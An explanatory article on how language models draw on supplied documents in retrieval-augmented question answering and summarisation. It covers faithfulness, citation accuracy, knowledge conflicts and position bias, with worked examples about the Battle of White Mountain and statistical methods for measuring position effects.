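# How language models use the documents they are given in summarisation and question answering

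## What it means for a model to use the text it is given

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its training on a very large body of writing lets it answer many questions without being given any documents, but people often supply them. A lawyer might paste in a contract and ask when it expires, or a company might connect a model to its product manuals so that customers can get answers from them. The answer should then come from the documents. The model can rely on them too little, by missing or overriding what they contain, or too much, by repeating material from documents that are wrong or do not contain the answer.

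Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. The *context* is all the text the model is given for one request, including the instructions, documents and question. The *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Both the request and the reply the model is writing count towards the window. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates the older size of 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

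The other source of an answer is *parametric memory*, which is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights stop changing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that what the weights hold may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. The weights also cannot hold a client's files or yesterday's news. When they lack an answer, models often invent one. Researchers call the answer a model gives without a document its *closed-book answer*, and they compare it with the answer the model gives with one to find out what the document changed.

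A language model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token in the context and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores, repeating this many times across successive layers. A date near the top of a long document can therefore make the same date more likely to appear in the answer. But the model's weights also affect this prediction, and the finished text does not show whether the date came from the document or from the weights.

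### From question to answer

An archive or a company's files may be far larger than any window, and most of it has no bearing on a given question. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means fetching documents for a question and having the model answer with them in its context. Suppose a reader asks a digital history library: in what year did the Battle of White Mountain take place? (It took place in 1620, near Prague, early in the Thirty Years' War.)

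Before anyone asks a question, software converts the library's books and web pages into plain text and cuts the text into chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for chunks with similar meanings, and an index stores the vectors beside the text, as *RAGTrace* (2025) describes. If a cut separates the name of the battle from its date, neither chunk gives the retriever both. To avoid this, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentence or section boundaries, with a small overlap between chunks.

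When the question arrives, the system may first rewrite it into a better search query. A retriever then looks for the chunks that match it best by vector similarity, shared words, or both. Vector similarity finds passages that describe the subject in different words, while word matching is often safer for names and identifiers. Many systems then reorder the candidates with a slower, more exact method, drop duplicates and trim the rest. The remaining passages go into the prompt with the question, ideally with their titles and dates, and the model writes an answer with citations. Pasting passages into the prompt is the default, and it works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt. Tang and colleagues also describe systems that add evidence deeper in the model, even by merging it into the weights.

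In newer "agentic" systems, the model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The passages it finds usually still go into its context, and it still has to use them.

### Present, used, correct

Suppose the library's system correctly replies "1620". The retriever may not have found a passage with the date, or it may have found one that the model didn't use. Whether the evidence is in the context, whether the model uses it and whether the answer is correct are separate matters, and a score for the final answer measures only the last. Tang and colleagues note that we can't use such a score to distinguish evidence the model ignored from evidence the search never found.

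*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows one way to separate the model's errors from search errors. For 2,989 questions on maternal and newborn care, the evaluators switched off the search and gave each model the guideline passages that contained the answer. A supplied document that contains the correct answer is called a *gold document*. Because the gold document was always in the context, a bad answer was the model's failure. The scores are an upper limit on performance in real use, where the search will sometimes return the wrong pages.

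It is harder to establish whether the model used a document, even when it cites one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says the same. The output is identical whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from memory and then attached a document that agreed.

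Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a controlled version of a test that Wallat and colleagues had devised. A small open model answered questions from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers copied four words of the model's sentence to the end of a passage it had not cited, then ran the question again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. On three sets of Wikipedia questions, between 9.1% and 14.8% of the citations tested moved in this way, compared with 2.9% on a set built from web pages. A citation is therefore weak evidence of where an answer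 came from. The model may still have used the Ledger article to compose its answer, because matching words only when choosing a citation would produce the same shift.

### Faithful and correct

*Faithfulness* means that an output agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not they are true, while *factual correctness* means that it agrees with the world, whatever the documents say. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a strict version of faithfulness for summaries. It instructs an automatic judge to pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it, though rewording is allowed.

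Faithfulness to a document and factual correctness are easy to confuse when the document is accurate, but when it is wrong, a model's output can have one without the other. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts to turn into sentences, and falsified some of the lists. One list put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which was correct but unfaithful to the list, although it had been instructed to preserve every value exactly. On a five-point scale, faithfulness scores averaged only about 0.05 points lower for falsified lists than for true ones.

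A statement in a summary can also be true but absent from the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about candidates for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. The reference summary, written by a journalist, adds "2016". They were willing to accept such additions when true, but in the summarisation systems they tested, more than 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong.

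When judging a system, it helps to mark each claim separately for whether the given text supports it and whether it is true. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, does this for answers about city neighbourhoods, which models write from a sheet of computed figures. In an invented example, the sheet for a part of Paris lists 79 restaurants and has nothing on transport. The model's answer names the district as the Marais and says it has "over 90 restaurants" and "three metro stations". The restaurant count misreads the sheet, the metro claim has no support in it, and the district name is correct although the sheet doesn't include it. A single mark for the whole answer would hide that the two errors have different causes and probably need different fixes.

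Terminology varies between papers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports a "factuality score" that measures faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied text. Wallat and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a citation faithful only if the cited document also helped cause the statement. It helps to check what each published figure counts before comparing it with another.

### One question, four passages

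We can ask a model the library question with four different sets of text. A *distractor* is a supplied document, often on a similar subject, that does not contain the answer.

| Text supplied | Good response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| One passage that dates the battle to 1620 | 1620, citing the passage | Another year, or a reply that the passage gives no date |
| One passage that describes the battle without dating it, and mentions the execution of rebel leaders in 1621 | A statement that the passage does not give the year | 1621; or 1620 with a citation to this passage |
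| One passage that dates the battle to 1626 | A reply that reports the passage's date and flags the conflict with other knowledge | 1626 as settled fact; or 1620 as if the passage gave it |
| The 1620 passage among nineteen distractors on the same war | 1620, citing the right passage | 1618 or 1632, taken from a distractor; or a reply that the date is missing |

A model can use its context too little or too much. Given the plain 1620 passage, it may overlook the date or answer from memory instead. If the passage lacks the answer or gets it wrong, the model may give whatever year is nearest. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two weaknesses, in which models ignore relevant text or are distracted by irrelevant text. With twenty passages, the model can make either mistake, by overlooking the gold document or by copying from the documents around it. The gold document's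 position may also matter, in the pattern known as *lost in the middle*.

A test with only passages like the first one would miss half of this, because a model that copies any year it finds would get full marks.

When the passage has no date, the good response is *abstention*, or declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. How strictly a model should abstain depends on its instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test whose prompts tell the model to use only the given document, so an answer from memory breaks the rules even if it is true. A general assistant could reasonably add that the year was 1620 if it makes clear that the date does not come from the passage. The worrying reply is "1620" with a citation to a page that does not contain the date, because a reader who knows the history will see nothing wrong.

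The 1626 passage creates a *knowledge conflict*, where a supplied document contradicts the model's parametric memory. Flagging the conflict is the safest reply when the instructions allow it, but specialists disagree about which source the model should follow, and their scoring methods reflect this. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) pair each of 3,629 questions about news events with a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer. They sort the replies into correct answers, false answers taken from the passage, abstentions and other errors, so "1626" would count as a failure. The same reply would earn full marks on the main score that Hagström and colleagues use, because the model followed its context.

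### Why a summary is harder to check

When a model summarises those passages, there is no longer a single gold document. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* that important information may be anywhere in the source, and that matching a summary's statements to their origins is not straightforward because the summary compresses and rephrases the text. For example, the sentence "The emperor's army ended the revolt in an afternoon, and its leaders paid with their lives" combines the outcome of a battle with an execution months later, and it may share almost no words with either passage.

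B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Where did you get that?* when they tried to link summary sentences to their sources automatically for intelligence analysts. Because one summary sentence may combine two or more source sentences, they had the software propose three supporting sentences instead of one, and the analysts who checked a small sample seemed to consider these links better. They also tried SummaC, an established program for checking whether a summary agrees with its source. It consistently gave higher scores to summaries made up of the source's own sentences than to paraphrases, so a low score may reflect only rewording.

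Omission is the other difficulty. An answer that leaves out the year has plainly failed, but a summary has to leave most things out, and readers can disagree about which. Checking faithfulness does not detect omissions. *MAM-AI* excludes omissions and refusals from its faithfulness failures because a reply that leaves something out invents nothing. A summary reporting only that a battle took place near Prague would be faithful but would not tell the reader who won. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* deals with the extreme cases by disqualifying replies that do not properly address the request. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) goes further, with a test on Formula 1 race strategy in which the complete list of relevant facts is known. When the score also required models to cover those facts, instead of only checking the claims they made, the ranking of the models reversed.

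## Testing whether position changes the answer to a question

Most experiments on position use questions, because short answers are easier to mark than summaries. In the library example with twenty passages, a model might answer "1620" when the gold document comes first and "1618" when it comes tenth, even though only the order of the passages has changed. *Position bias* is a change in performance caused only by where the relevant text appears in the context. To measure it, a tester has to move the relevant text and keep everything else the same.

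### How to run the test

The tester needs several hundred questions, each with a gold document and a fixed set of distractors. For each question, they write several prompts that contain the same documents and differ only in the position of the gold document. The distractors stay in the same order. With twenty documents, the usual positions for the gold document are 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The model answers every prompt, and the tester calculates its accuracy at each position.

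In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) run each question two more times to find how far those scores could move. A run without the gold document gives a floor, which counts the answers the model gets from parametric memory or by luck. A run with the gold document alone gives a ceiling, which counts the questions it can answer with no other documents to search through. A flat curve means little without the floor and ceiling. For example, the smallest Transformer they tested answered only 0.9% of the questions with the gold document alone, so moving the document could make hardly any difference.

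The floor may be lower than the closed-book score, because the distractors are still there and may mislead the model. Comparing the two scores shows how much harm the distractors do.

If A(p) is the accuracy with the gold document at position p, four measures describe the curve:

- The *spread* is the highest A(p) minus the lowest.
- *Worst-position accuracy* is the lowest A(p).
- The *start advantage* is accuracy at the first position minus accuracy in the middle.
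- The *end advantage* is accuracy at the last position minus accuracy in the middle.

Papers often call the last two primacy and recency. Papers also differ in which positions they count as the middle. For the middle, the calculations below use the average of all tested positions between the first and the last.

*Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring accuracy at the position where a model does worst, because a retriever won't reliably put the document containing the answer at either end of the input. Mean accuracy can rise even when this worst-position accuracy falls. One training method in the paper's comparison raised the mean accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, from 56.6% to 63.4%, but cut its worst-position accuracy from 51.3% to 46.7% because the model became much worse at using the first document.

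Even worst-position accuracy is an average over questions. A model could score 90% at each of five positions but miss a different tenth of the questions at each one. Its accuracy curve would be flat, yet it would fail half of the questions at some position. The result for each question is therefore worth keeping along with the totals.

The marking rule can also distort the comparison. Many tests accept any reply that contains a correct answer, so "1618 or 1620" would pass if either year was right. Ma and colleagues point out that this favours long replies, and the models they compared wrote replies of 2 to 35 words. They had another language model mark the replies, showing it the question, the accepted answers and the reply, but not the documents or their order. A second judge model agreed with it on more than 92% of replies.

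### The 2023 experiment

The pattern is named after *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. The distractors were the passages that a retriever rated most relevant among those without the answer, so the model had to pick out the paragraph with the answer from others on similar subjects. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

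With twenty documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.8% when the gold document came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The table gives the results for four of the models tested, with the measures calculated from the published scores. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy at positions 1, 5, 10, 15, 20 | Spread | Start advantage | End advantage | No documents | Gold document alone |
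|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8, 57.2, 53.8, 55.4, 63.2 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6, 57.4, 55.3, 52.5, 55.0 | 16.1 | 13.5 | −0.1 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7, 51.8, 52.2, 52.7, 56.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9, 55.9, 56.8, 57.2, 60.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 48.3 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5 received twenty documents, one of which held the answer. Its accuracy was 75.8% when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 55.5% on average across the three middle positions. This gives a start advantage of 20.3 percentage points and an end advantage of 7.7. At the worst position, its accuracy was 53.8%, slightly below the 56.1% it scored closed-book, with no documents.

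That well-known result applies to only one of the four models in the table. MPT-30B scored 20 points above its closed-book score even at its worst position. Accuracy for MPT-30B and Claude-1.3 already varied fairly little with position in 2023, but both models scored far below their accuracy with the gold document alone, so a small spread doesn't show that a model uses its documents well. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 had a higher average over the five positions than Claude-1.3 (61.1% against 58.0%), but Claude-1.3 had the higher worst-position accuracy.

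Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the dip. The distractors ran from most to least relevant, as search results usually do, so a model might have learned to favour the top of the list. When they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, the dip remained. It also remained with distractors drawn at random from Wikipedia, although every model scored higher. The version of GPT-3.5 with a context window four times as large showed the dip too, scoring within 0.3 points of the ordinary version at every position.

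The researchers also tested key-value retrieval, to separate finding a piece of text from understanding it. The model received a list of paired random identifiers, such as long strings of letters and digits, and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect. The larger-window GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in a list of 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens). When the request appeared before the list as well as after it, the same model got every pair right. Repeating the question hardly changed the results with Wikipedia documents, so a change that helps with a simple lookup task may not help with real text.

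Later work found other effects of position. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, places the evidence at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most of the models it tested did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, they often used evidence at the very start less well than evidence in the middle.

### What newer models do

The dip has become much shallower in plain question answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with twenty documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. They required an exact match with the expected answer. These are the spreads, in percentage points, for six of their eight models, all answering without extended reasoning:

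| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the largest spread in every language, while GPT-5.2's spread stayed below 3 points in all of them. Arabic was harder for some large models as well as small ones, and both DeepSeek models had spreads above 6 points in it. A company that serves readers in several languages should test each language, because a model that position barely affects in English may be affected more in another language.

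GPT-3.5's 22 points and GPT-5.2's 2.1 come from different tests. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same question set, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages that closely matched the question. Random distractors are easier to rule out, but the 2023 models still had a dip with them, so the difference in distractors probably explains only part of the improvement.

The same paper reports much larger numbers for multiple-choice questions. In one setting, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. These numbers measure a preference for certain answer labels, though they are easy to mistake for results about documents.

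Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in their "thinking" modes, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Accuracy varied less across positions than it did without the reasoning. The researchers then examined 65 questions on which the thinking version of V3.2 was right at more positions than the ordinary version. In 25, the ordinary version had failed to compare documents that conflicted. In 18, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation.

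These cases suggest that reasoning helps because the model compares more of the documents before it answers. They include only questions where reasoning did better, so we can't tell from them how often it did worse. The ordinary versions also had English spreads of under 3 points, which left little to correct. Reasoning uses extra tokens and time on every question, so a builder would need to see a real position problem before using it to reduce position effects.

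### How much of a spread is chance

A different set of 500 questions would have produced slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p, measured on n independent questions, as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% accuracy on 500 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 66% to 74%.

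The spread is noisier than a single score because it is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, both picked after the results are in. If a model has the same true accuracy at every position, its five measured scores will still differ a little. The spread can never be negative, so its average will be above zero even though the model has no position bias.

If the five scores were independent, a model with no position bias would have an average spread of nearly 5 points between its highest and lowest scores. This estimate uses d2, a factor from factory quality control. JMP (2026), a maker of statistics software, defines d2 as the expected range of several independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. For five values, d2 is 2.326, according to Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)*. Multiplying this by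 the standard error of 2.05 points gives 4.8 points.

In practice the chance spread is smaller, because the same questions are used at every position, and a question that is hard at one position tends to be hard at the others. The chance spread depends on how many answers change between right and wrong when the gold document moves. If 8% change between any two positions, with as many becoming right as becoming wrong, the standard error of the difference between two positions is √(0.08/500), or about 1.3 points, and the average spread from chance alone is about 2.1 points. If 20% change, the average spread is about 3.3 points.

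We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.2's English spread of 2.1 points whether the model has a position bias. Most of the other English spreads in the table are also small enough to be due to chance. However, Li and colleagues report that most of their models did better with the gold document at the start or end than in the middle, and chance alone would not favour the same positions in model after model. The models all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but a small real effect of position still seems likely.

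Larger effects are easy to confirm at this scale. Ma and colleagues measured a spread of 12.2 points for Vicuna-7B on 452 questions, and 11.3 points on another 735 questions that they set aside until they had settled on their methods.

A tester can measure the effect of position more precisely with the same number of questions by pairing the scores for each question. They subtract each question's score at one position from its score at the other, then calculate the standard error of those differences. Miller recommends this whenever two sets of results share their questions. It is also better to choose the comparisons in advance, because the start advantage averages zero for a model with no position bias, but the spread does not.

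Behera and colleagues use a bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for these measures. They draw questions at random from their set, with repeats allowed, until they have a new set of the same size, keeping each question's results at all ten positions together. They then recalculate the start and end advantages. They repeat this process 10,000 times and use the range that holds the central 95% of the results as the interval for each measure.

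A precise estimate requires many questions. If 8% of answers change between two positions, 500 questions give a margin of about 2.5 points either way on the difference in accuracy, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,100 questions. Questions that share a document, such as 500 questions about ten product manuals, add less information than the same number of questions about separate documents. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error up to three times as large on one reading-comprehension test.

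### Model design and prompt wording

The models discussed so far are all Transformers, in which attention gives each token direct access to every earlier one. State-space models read the text in order and carry forward a running state of fixed size, which must hold any information used later. Behera and colleagues compared the two designs on 800 of Liu's questions, using ten documents and testing all ten positions. Their main comparison used three models, each with nearly 3 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The advantages are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

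| Model | Start advantage | End advantage | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) | 9.1% | 64.0% |
| State-space (Mamba) | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) | 11.5% | 61.5% |
| State-space (Mamba-2) | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) | 12.8% | 61.9% |

All three models did better with the gold document at the end, but only the Transformer also did better with it at the start. Their floors and ceilings are similar, so this difference is unlikely to come from one model being better at the questions. But the models also differ in depth and in how they represent position, and either could contribute to the difference.

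Behera and colleagues also compared two 8-billion-parameter state-space models trained on the same data, one of which had some attention layers added. The start advantage was 1.9 points larger in the model with attention, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4. This fits the idea that attention favours the start, but it could also be chance. The researchers call all these results exploratory and have kept back 1,855 questions for a later confirmatory test.

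Prompt wording changed the results about as much as model design did. On 200 questions, putting the question both before and after the documents raised a state-space model's advantage from having the relevant document at the start from zero to 10.3 points. Putting the question only before the documents cut the advantage of the end position from 7 points to 1. A different prompt template reduced the Transformer's advantage at the start from 7 points to 0.5. These figures are rough, since in an early check that also used 200 questions, the interval for the gain from moving the document from the middle to the start was 12 points wide.

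A builder can't safely assume that a position curve from a paper holds for their own prompt, so the test should use the finished system's template. Behera and colleagues also checked the test itself by treating a document without the answer as if it were the gold one. The start advantage was 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero, so the procedure did not create a position effect where there should be none.

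### Images and live search results

Document position still matters a great deal in some systems that answer questions about images from retrieved text. *BERAG* (2026) tests the same 256 questions with the gold document at different positions in a list of twenty. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the gold document was between fifth and twelfth. The newer Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall, but it still did much better when the gold document was among the first four.

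*Lost at the End* (2026) reports a similar preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, based on 240 questions that each had two gold documents. The model scored 9.2 points higher (4.2 to 14.6) with one gold document in first place than with two in fifth and tenth place.

Order may matter less with live search results than the test suggests. The test supplies exactly one gold document, whereas a real search may return several or none, along with highly misleading distractors. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*. In the controlled test, with five passages and weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on position. Adding one highly misleading passage lowered its score by about 6 points on average, and the drop was largest when that passage came last.

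They then gave the models the top five passages from actual searches and tried five ways of ordering them. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no order was significantly better than random shuffling for any model. They attribute this to good retrievers ranking both helpful and misleading passages near the top, so that any order that moves the helpful ones to a position the model favours tends to move the misleading ones there too. The controlled test is still the right way to find out whether a model has position bias, but it overstates how much a builder would gain by reordering search results.

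### When the question itself moves

In all these tests the question stays in one place, usually at the end, and only the evidence moves. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the question instead. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long context, and filled the rest with other problems and their worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models at about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems per condition.

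Some models were much less accurate when the problem was in the middle of the context. When the surrounding problems had worked solutions and the context was 64,000 tokens long, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Three of the four newest models in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, lost no more than 4 points under the same conditions. But all four of the newest models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and context length, when the surrounding problems had no solutions.

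The researchers then repeated the problem. These are the newest models' scores at 8,000 tokens, with unsolved problems as the surrounding text:

| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |

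A second copy in the middle helped some models, but a copy at the end brought every model back to within 4 points of its normal score, so they could solve the problems. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers repeated this check only on older models. Two recovered fully, and two stayed 10 and 12 points short. With 50 problems per condition, gaps of that size could be due to chance, but a fall from 100% to 44% is too large for chance to explain.

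These results seem to conflict with the nearly flat curves that Li and colleagues found, especially since DeepSeek-V4 has an English spread of only 2.7 points in their test, but the two tests set different tasks. In Li's test the question is always clear, and the model must find the passage that helps. In Zhang's test the model must also identify which of many similar problems to solve. When models got a problem in the middle wrong, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of wrong answers at the end. These figures come from the five older models, but they suggest that the models were often solving the wrong problem.

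The two studies largely agree when the surrounding text is unrelated prose, which is the closest match to ordinary question answering because it contains no other problem to solve. Of the five older models, three stayed within 4 points of their end score at every length. Qwen 2.5-7B was the main exception, losing about 30 points at the two longer lengths. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect interference from competing questions rather than a weakness at reading the middle. Adding a repeated copy of the problem does not show which explanation is right, because the copy also makes the problem more recent and more prominent.

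The risk is greatest when the documents themselves contain requests, as customer emails and exam papers do. Putting the user's question after the documents avoids the arrangement in which these models failed. Developers' published scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four newest models and found none of the seven established long-context benchmarks they were looking for.

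## Testing which parts of a document a summary draws on

To study position bias in a summary, a tester must first find which parts of the source its statements came from. Ravaut and colleagues published the first large study of this at the ACL 2024 conference. They had six models summarise documents from ten collections, all of which include reference summaries for comparison.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, which has a context window of 16,000 tokens, and five open models with smaller windows: Flan-UL2 (2,000), Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B (4,000), and Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B (8,000). Five of the collections contain short texts: two sets of news articles, Reddit posts, chat dialogues, and Multi-XScience, which has groups of scientific abstracts. The other five contain long texts: two sets of scientific papers, government reports, television transcripts, and Multi-News, which has groups of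 news articles. The researchers used up to 1,000 items from each collection, or 300 with GPT-3.5 to save money.

### Matching words to places

Their first method finds pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with its source. Suppose a summary of a 2,000-word article on the Thirty Years' War contains the pair "near Prague". A program finds every place the pair occurs in the article, say at words 140 and 1,730. It divides the article into 20 equal bins, here of 100 words each, so these matches fall into bins 2 and 18. After doing this for every distinct pair in the summary, the program calculates each bin's share of all the matches. A summary that drew evenly on the article would have about 5% in each bin.

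News stories usually open with the main facts, so a good summary of one should rely on the opening. The researchers therefore traced the reference summaries in the same way. Most of these summaries did rely on the opening, but the models' summaries relied on it more in every collection, with far more matches in the first fifth of the text.

The researchers compared the models' distributions with the references' using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely the largest gap between two cumulative distributions is to arise by chance. The difference was significant in 51 of 55 combinations of model and collection. They left Flan-UL2 out of the five collections of long texts because it performed so badly on them. Three of the four exceptions involved the chat dialogues, which average only 127 words. The test probably overstates the certainty because word pairs from one summary are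 not independent of each other, but the same tendency in all ten collections is hard to dismiss.

The first method has a serious flaw for long documents. The government reports average about 11,000 tokens, and a model with a 4,000-token window receives only about the first third of a report that long, so its summary has to draw on the opening. The second method therefore counts only the text that fitted into the window, and it matches whole sentences.

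The program starts with no source sentences selected. At each step it adds the one that most improves the word overlap between the selection and the summary, and it stops when no further sentence improves it. The measure of overlap is ROUGE-1 F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the selection and the summary. Take the summary "The emperor's army won near Prague in 1620", which has eight words, and three source sentences:

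- A: "The emperor's army won the battle."
- B: "They fought near Prague in November 1620."
- C: "The leaders of the revolt were executed in 1621."

| Selection | Words selected | Words shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| A and B | 13 | 8 | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| A, B and C | 22 | 8 | 16/30 = 0.53 |

The program keeps A and B and rejects C. It then sorts the chosen sentences into ten bins by their position in the visible text.

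With this method, the first and last tenths of the window supplied far more of the matched sentences than the other tenths did. This U shape was clearest for the medical papers and television transcripts, where every model showed it. The models' windows differ in length, so the last tenth holds different parts of the same document for different models. The way the documents are written is therefore unlikely to explain why different models draw heavily on the last tenth.

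The pattern also held when the researchers changed how the models chose each next word. It was stronger in the versions of Llama-2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers suspect that models acquire it during initial training.

### Whether later material means a worse summary

A summary that draws mostly on a document's opening may still be good if the opening contains everything important. Ravaut and colleagues therefore checked whether summary quality falls when the important material comes later. They matched each reference summary to source sentences, took the average position of those sentences as the position of the important material, and correlated that position with five automatic quality scores.

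They used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on rank order. A negative value means that summaries scored lower when the important material came later. These are the averages for two of the models:

| Score | What it measures | Mistral-7B, short texts | Mistral-7B, long texts | GPT-3.5, short texts | GPT-3.5, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with the reference | −0.08 | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
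| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the reference | −0.17 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| A3CU | Facts shared with the reference | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| SummaC | Agreement with the source | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 grade | Overall quality from 1 to 5, judged from the source | −0.06 | −0.34 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The three scores that use the reference all fall as the important material moves later, though mostly by a modest amount. SummaC often rises instead. On one set of news articles, its correlation with position for GPT-3.5 was 0.59. SummaC only checks whether the source supports what the summary contains, so a summary that covers the opening accurately but misses a key fact near the end should lose marks only on the other three scores. This does not explain why SummaC rises. The GPT-3.5 grades are hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, the grader may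 also handle the middle poorly.

The method has other weaknesses. If half of the important sentences are at the start of a document and half are at the end, their average position is the middle. A rank correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a U shape. Documents that make their main points late may also be harder to summarise for other reasons.

### Moving one document, then replacing the middle

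To control for these differences, Ravaut and colleagues used groups of documents that would still make sense when reordered. They took 329 groups of seven abstracts from Multi-XScience and 219 groups of five articles from Multi-News.

In the first experiment, the researchers kept one relevant document from each group and filled the other places with documents from an unrelated group. They labelled each document as relevant or irrelevant, told the model to summarise only the relevant one, and tested that document in every position. Scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last. Flan-UL2 did best when it was last, Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B when it was first, and the Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 when it was in either of those positions. When the relevant document was in the middle, some scores were lower than those the researchers got by shuffling inputs and summaries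 at random.

GPT-3.5's summaries were less informative and less faithful to the relevant document when it was in the middle. They stayed coherent and well written at every position, so a reader could not have noticed the decline from the quality of the writing. This is the study's best evidence of a position effect, because only the position changed. But finding one labelled document among irrelevant ones is close to question answering, while an ordinary summary has to combine several relevant documents.

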